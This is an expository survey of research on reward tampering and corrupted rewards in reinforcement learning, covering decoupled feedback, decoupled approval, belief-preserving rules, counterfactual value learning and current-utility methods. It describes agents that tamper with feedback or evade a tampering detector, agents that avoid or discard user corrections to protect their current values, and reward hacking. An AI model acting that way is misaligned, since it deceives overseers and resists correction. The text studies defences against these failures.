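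An agent's *regret* measures how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for the same world would. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every world, we can construct a mirror world where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor errors exactly hide the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way.

If the agent collects a true reward of g over t steps in the original world, it collects t − g in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The best possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's regrets are

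- original world: M − g
- mirror world: (t − m) − (t − g) = g − m

These two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world, so one of them is at least half of M − m. If sensor errors can take any form, even the cleverest agent has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst agent. The robot can't tell whether the reward in the shower is false, or whether showering is truly excellent and the reward for baking cakes is false.

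Limiting the number of states with corrupt rewards doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. Even if the agent can go anywhere and stay there, most states are good, and at most two of 100 are corrupt, in the worst case it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step. This happens because it settles in the state that looks best and can't find out whether that state is corrupt.

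This theorem concerns the worst of the worlds the agent considers possible, so it is compatible with the case for maximising a posterior mean, which is based on an average over all of them. A designer can ignore the worst case if they trust the agent's probabilities, but otherwise they need better evidence.

### Checking one place from another

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can learn the reward for being in the shower only by standing in the shower, where its sensor fails. With *decoupled* feedback, an agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, it could ask someone whether it should shower.

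Suppose there are two rooms, each truly worth 0 or 1, and the sensor is faulty in at most one of them. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent instead receives a report about both rooms in each room, and both reports are "first room 0, second room 1". If this were wrong, the sensor would have to be faulty in both rooms, so it must be right.

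More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, since at most q of those reports are wrong and the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward has a regret per step that falls to zero in the long run.

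They think stories could provide this kind of feedback, since an agent can hear a story almost anywhere and a story can describe almost any situation. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could too. Watching what people do is less reliable, because people's actions mostly give information about the situations they can reach from where they are.

The majority rule corrects only errors that depend on where the agent is. If Ana overrates parsley, she will overrate it in every room, and a vote among her answers will repeat the mistake. Decoupled feedback therefore protects against a faulty or hijacked channel, but not against an evaluator's own errors. The paper's experiments tested quantilisation rather than decoupled feedback, so they provide no evidence about how well decoupled feedback works in practice.

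### Rating an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a related idea to human feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only this rating. The supervisor's approval should already account for later consequences, so the agent maximises it one step at a time, as in MONA.

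Suppose Ana gives cooking an approval of 1 and tampering with her ratings an approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating the robot receives, whichever action that rating is for. The robot currently cooks half the time and tampers half the time.

| Action rated | Ana's approval | Average rating when she rates the action taken | Average rating when she rates a separate action |
|---|---|---|---|
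| Cooking | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If Ana rates the action taken, training reinforces tampering. If she rates a separately drawn action, cooking and tampering each receive the extra 10 points half the time, so cooking stays 1 point ahead.

The general proof is short. Let k be the action rated, δ(k) the supervisor's approval of it, and c the amount that tampering adds. A policy gradient method changes the policy in proportion to the rating times ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes k more probable. Because c doesn't depend on k, the average change is

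E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The last factor is Σ π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Tampering can make individual updates noisier, but it doesn't change their average.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

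| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent whose reward is secure gains nothing by moving the blocks, so the 6% in the last row is probably accidental bumps. Most of the improvement came from looking only one step ahead, which left the agent no reason to seek out the blocks, though it still used them when it came across them on its way to the apples. Rating a separate action largely removed the remaining incentive to use them. A version based on Q-learning showed a similar but weaker effect, with tampering falling from 26% to 12% of episodes.

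The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and it lowered the reward or ended the episode when it found any. It caught every case when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

The proof requires tampering to raise all ratings equally. If tampering added 10 only to its own ratings, it would average 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the example, while cooking would average 1. But if the robot tampered 5% of the time, tampering would average 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and training would still favour cooking. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the protection often holds when such tampering is rare, but haven't proved it.

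People may be harder to protect than the blocks in the experiment. A robot that persuades Ana that flattery is good for her raises her ratings of flattery in particular. She would also have to judge actions whose results she never sees. In the experiment, a network trained on the true reward gave the approval, so we can learn little from the results about supervisors who make mistakes.

### Forbidding actions that shift the agent's beliefs

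Everitt and Hutter protect the agent's beliefs about values by restricting what it may do. In their chess example, the program preferred to lose with its sensor fixed at 1, because this made it certain of a false utility function that values losing. Their remedy compares two probabilities for each state s and reward r:

- B(r | s), the probability that the agent will observe r in s
- C(r | s), the probability that s is really worth r, according to the agent's current beliefs about utility

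An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, the probability of each reward reading equals the probability that the state's utility has that value. The rule forbids losing with the sensor fixed at 1, because a reading of 1 would be certain but a utility of 1 would not.

To see why the rule removes the incentive, consider what the agent expects to believe about a utility function u after an allowed action. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s the value r and 0 otherwise. The expected posterior probability of u is then

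Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) × Σ C(r | s, u) = C(u)

with both sums over r. B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel because they are equal, and the last sum is 1 because u gives s exactly one value. The value of an allowed action therefore simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

summed over states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it. Losing at chess is now worth −1/3, as it was with a working sensor, and no change to the sensor that the rule allows can improve on that.

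The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

The rule doesn't exclude every corrupted sensor. If the two utility functions were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test after a loss, because each reading would still have a probability of 50%. The agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. But it would have no incentive to choose this sensor, since losing would be worth 0 with any sensor the rule allows.

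One attraction of this method is that designers don't have to specify what counts as tampering. They only need to be able to query the two probabilities.

Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a model with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3, and one always read 3. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose the sensor that read 3. Under most settings, the agent bound by the rule could choose only the accurate sensor.

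The theorem requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is honest. In the test, Everitt and Hutter achieved this by calculating C from B, using two states they knew to be honest. They don't know how well this would work with many more utility functions, or if no set of probabilities fitted exactly. Exact agreement is also very strict. The rule forbids any action with even a one in a million chance of breaking the sensor, which for a real robot might exclude almost every action. They leave open whether approximate agreement would be enough.

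The theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward. The agent therefore never gets to use what it has learned, although the purpose of value learning is to improve later decisions.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues protect value learning by basing it on something the agent can't affect. They illustrate this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If we tell it to maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If we tell it to maximise the one that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the message would otherwise have been.

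To apply this to any learning process, the designer chooses a fixed default policy π. For each possible environment μ, the agent uses the reward function that the process would have learned under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

where the sum runs over complete histories h. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right, so the agent can discover the result but can't change it.

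The comparison agent in the career-advice grid worked this way. Its default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct instead. When the parents disagree, the designer's choice of default policy decides the child's career. The method keeps the agent from making that choice, but it doesn't help the designer make it well.

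The counterfactual is also difficult to define. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the learning process is asking a parent, someone has to specify what "asking" and "parent" mean. The agent then has to predict what would have happened in a world that never existed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says the agent can do this if people's feedback has stable causes that it can learn about, and if those causes work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

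They also warn that such an agent may ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the default is for Ana's robot to stay in its cupboard. Instead, it bakes a walnut cake, Ben turns out to be allergic, and Ana tells it never to use walnuts again. If the robot had stayed in the cupboard, nobody would have discovered the allergy, and Ana would not have objected to walnuts. A robot that judged her correction strictly by the default policy could therefore ignore it and use walnuts again.

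Even when the counterfactual is well defined, the agent has an incentive to find out more about it. This incentive is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues note that it might, for instance, lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

### Judging a change by present values

*Current-utility optimisation* allows an agent's values to change but judges every plan by the values it has now. If R_k is the agent's reward function at the time k when it makes the plan, and R_t is its reward function at a later time t, then

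- an ordinary agent maximises Σ R_t(s_t)
- a current-utility agent maximises Σ R_k(s_t)

Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward function to give 1,000 points for an empty kitchen. An ordinary agent would count those points when deciding whether to make the change, but a current-utility agent would judge the result by its current reward function and count only the missed dinner. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that could change any part of their own code.

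The main example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the function when the agent walks past, and the agent can also reach switches that change what it is rewarded for. The table shows what an optimal agent of each kind would do.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets the switches to pay for both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
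| Current-utility agent that expects its values to affect its later choices | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Current-utility agent that plans as if its values will never change | Doesn't avoid the user or use the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner whose default policy is to visit the user | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

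The agent that avoids the user never tampers with its reward function directly. It avoids the user because a correction would make it collect diamonds later, which would be a loss by its current values. Protecting its values from change therefore preserves the designers' mistake.

The agent that ignores possible changes doesn't have this problem, but it also has no reason to protect its values from accidents or unauthorized changes. Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function or being able to correct it. They also suggest a combination, in which an agent uses a learning process it can't influence and plans as if people will never replace that process. The agent would then have no reason to stop people from replacing the process if it turned out to be faulty.

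These conclusions assume that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people could see the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Testing an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn current-utility optimisation into a practical training method. Their agent stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The agent also has a reward model and a value function, which together represent its present values. It handles each new experience as follows:

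1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience and continues training as usual.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a fixed number of steps on the old experiences alone, and the other trains for equally long on the old experiences plus the new one.
3. It simulates how both copies would behave and scores them by its present values. The score is the reward model's total over n steps plus the value function's estimate of everything after that.
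4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other one, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

Suppose Ana's robot holds a photograph of a lasagne in front of its camera and receives 100 points. A copy of the robot that learned from this experience would hold up photographs all evening. The robot's current reward model assigns a low value to an evening without cooking, so the robot discards the experience.

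The researchers tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots.

| Task | How the agent could get undeserved reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Repeatedly use a tile that pays 5 points but moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut that costs points only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
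| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes unwanted rocks pay 10 points |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Hold the arm in one small region to press a hidden button worth 50 points |
| Ant, a walking robot | Hit the ground hard while moving forward, which makes a sensor add a bonus |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Run fast with the front end low, which makes a sensor add a bonus |

The standard learning algorithms exploited these flaws. In all seven tasks, agents trained with the new method reached a final true performance similar to that of agents trained on the true reward. In a version of Box Moving where the extra 5 points didn't interfere with moving the box, the agent accepted every experience and learned the best policy, so the method doesn't just reject everything surprising.

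However, a simpler method worked nearly as often. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after its initial training and left out the test, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The test made a difference where the frozen model contained errors, notably in Absent Supervisor, where the agent learned to hack without the test. The evidence that the test is useful therefore comes from only a few tasks.

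The copies need to train long enough to show where an experience would lead. A version that compared the policy before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent hacking. A single step rarely changes the behaviour, and by the time one does, the agent's own value estimates already favour the hack. Training the copies also takes time. On the simulated robots, the method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as standard training.

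Most of the tests also gave the agent an accurate simulator for step 3. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when the simulator tracked which tomatoes were really watered, which is the information the bucket hides. A learned simulator was good enough in Box Moving, the only task tested with one.

### How much worse an accepted experience can make the agent

Let J₊ be the true value of the copy that learned from the new experience and J₀ the true value of the other copy. Let Ĵ₊ and Ĵ₀ be the scores the agent gives them. Suppose each score is within ε of the true value. If the agent accepts the experience, then Ĵ₊ ≥ Ĵ₀, so

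J₊ ≥ Ĵ₊ − ε ≥ Ĵ₀ − ε ≥ J₀ − 2ε

Therefore, an accepted experience can lower the copy's true value by at most 2ε, and the agent never rejects an experience that would have raised it by more than 2ε.

With an accurate simulator and enough simulated runs, ε is at most

ε_R × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. If γ = 0.9, n = 10, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Q = 2, this gives 0.65 + 0.70 = 1.35, so an accepted experience can cost up to 2.7 points. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real loss to be smaller, because the agent scores both copies with the same models and many of the errors should cancel.

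The theorem's guarantee depends on ε_R, the reward model's largest error in any situation, including situations the agent has never encountered. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary dinners can still be 5 points wrong about undercooked rice with parsley, and the theorem then guarantees very little. It also covers only one decision at a time, so many accepted experiences could each make the agent slightly worse.

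### When the present values are wrong

The method needs initial training on data without reward hacking, since otherwise the agent can't tell progress from cheating. Without this training, the method did no better than the standard algorithm in Box Moving. After 300 steps of initial training, all ten runs avoided hacking.

The data for the gridworlds came from versions with the flaw removed, which is possible only if the designer already knows about the flaw. The data for the simulated robots came from random movements, which rarely trigger the flaws. Neither approach would be easy to apply to a language model, since people wrote much of its training data and may have rewarded flattery themselves.

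If the reward model already assigns high value to the wrong thing, the test preserves that mistake. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat in CoastRunners. Once the reward model has learned to give points for hitting the blocks, a copy that circles forever gets a high score, so the agent accepts the experience.

The agent could also reject an attempt to correct it. Suppose the robot's reward model learned from photographs and predicts 8 points for a risotto with parsley. Ana tastes the undercooked rice and gives it 3. Because the rating is surprising, the robot tests it. The copy that learns from her rating uses less parsley, so the current reward model gives the copy's dinners lower scores and the robot discards the rating.

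To the robot, Ana's correction looks much like tampering, because both are unexpected rewards that would lead to behaviour it currently considers worse. Designers could exempt her ratings from the test, but they would then need another way to prevent the robot from forging those ratings or influencing what she says.
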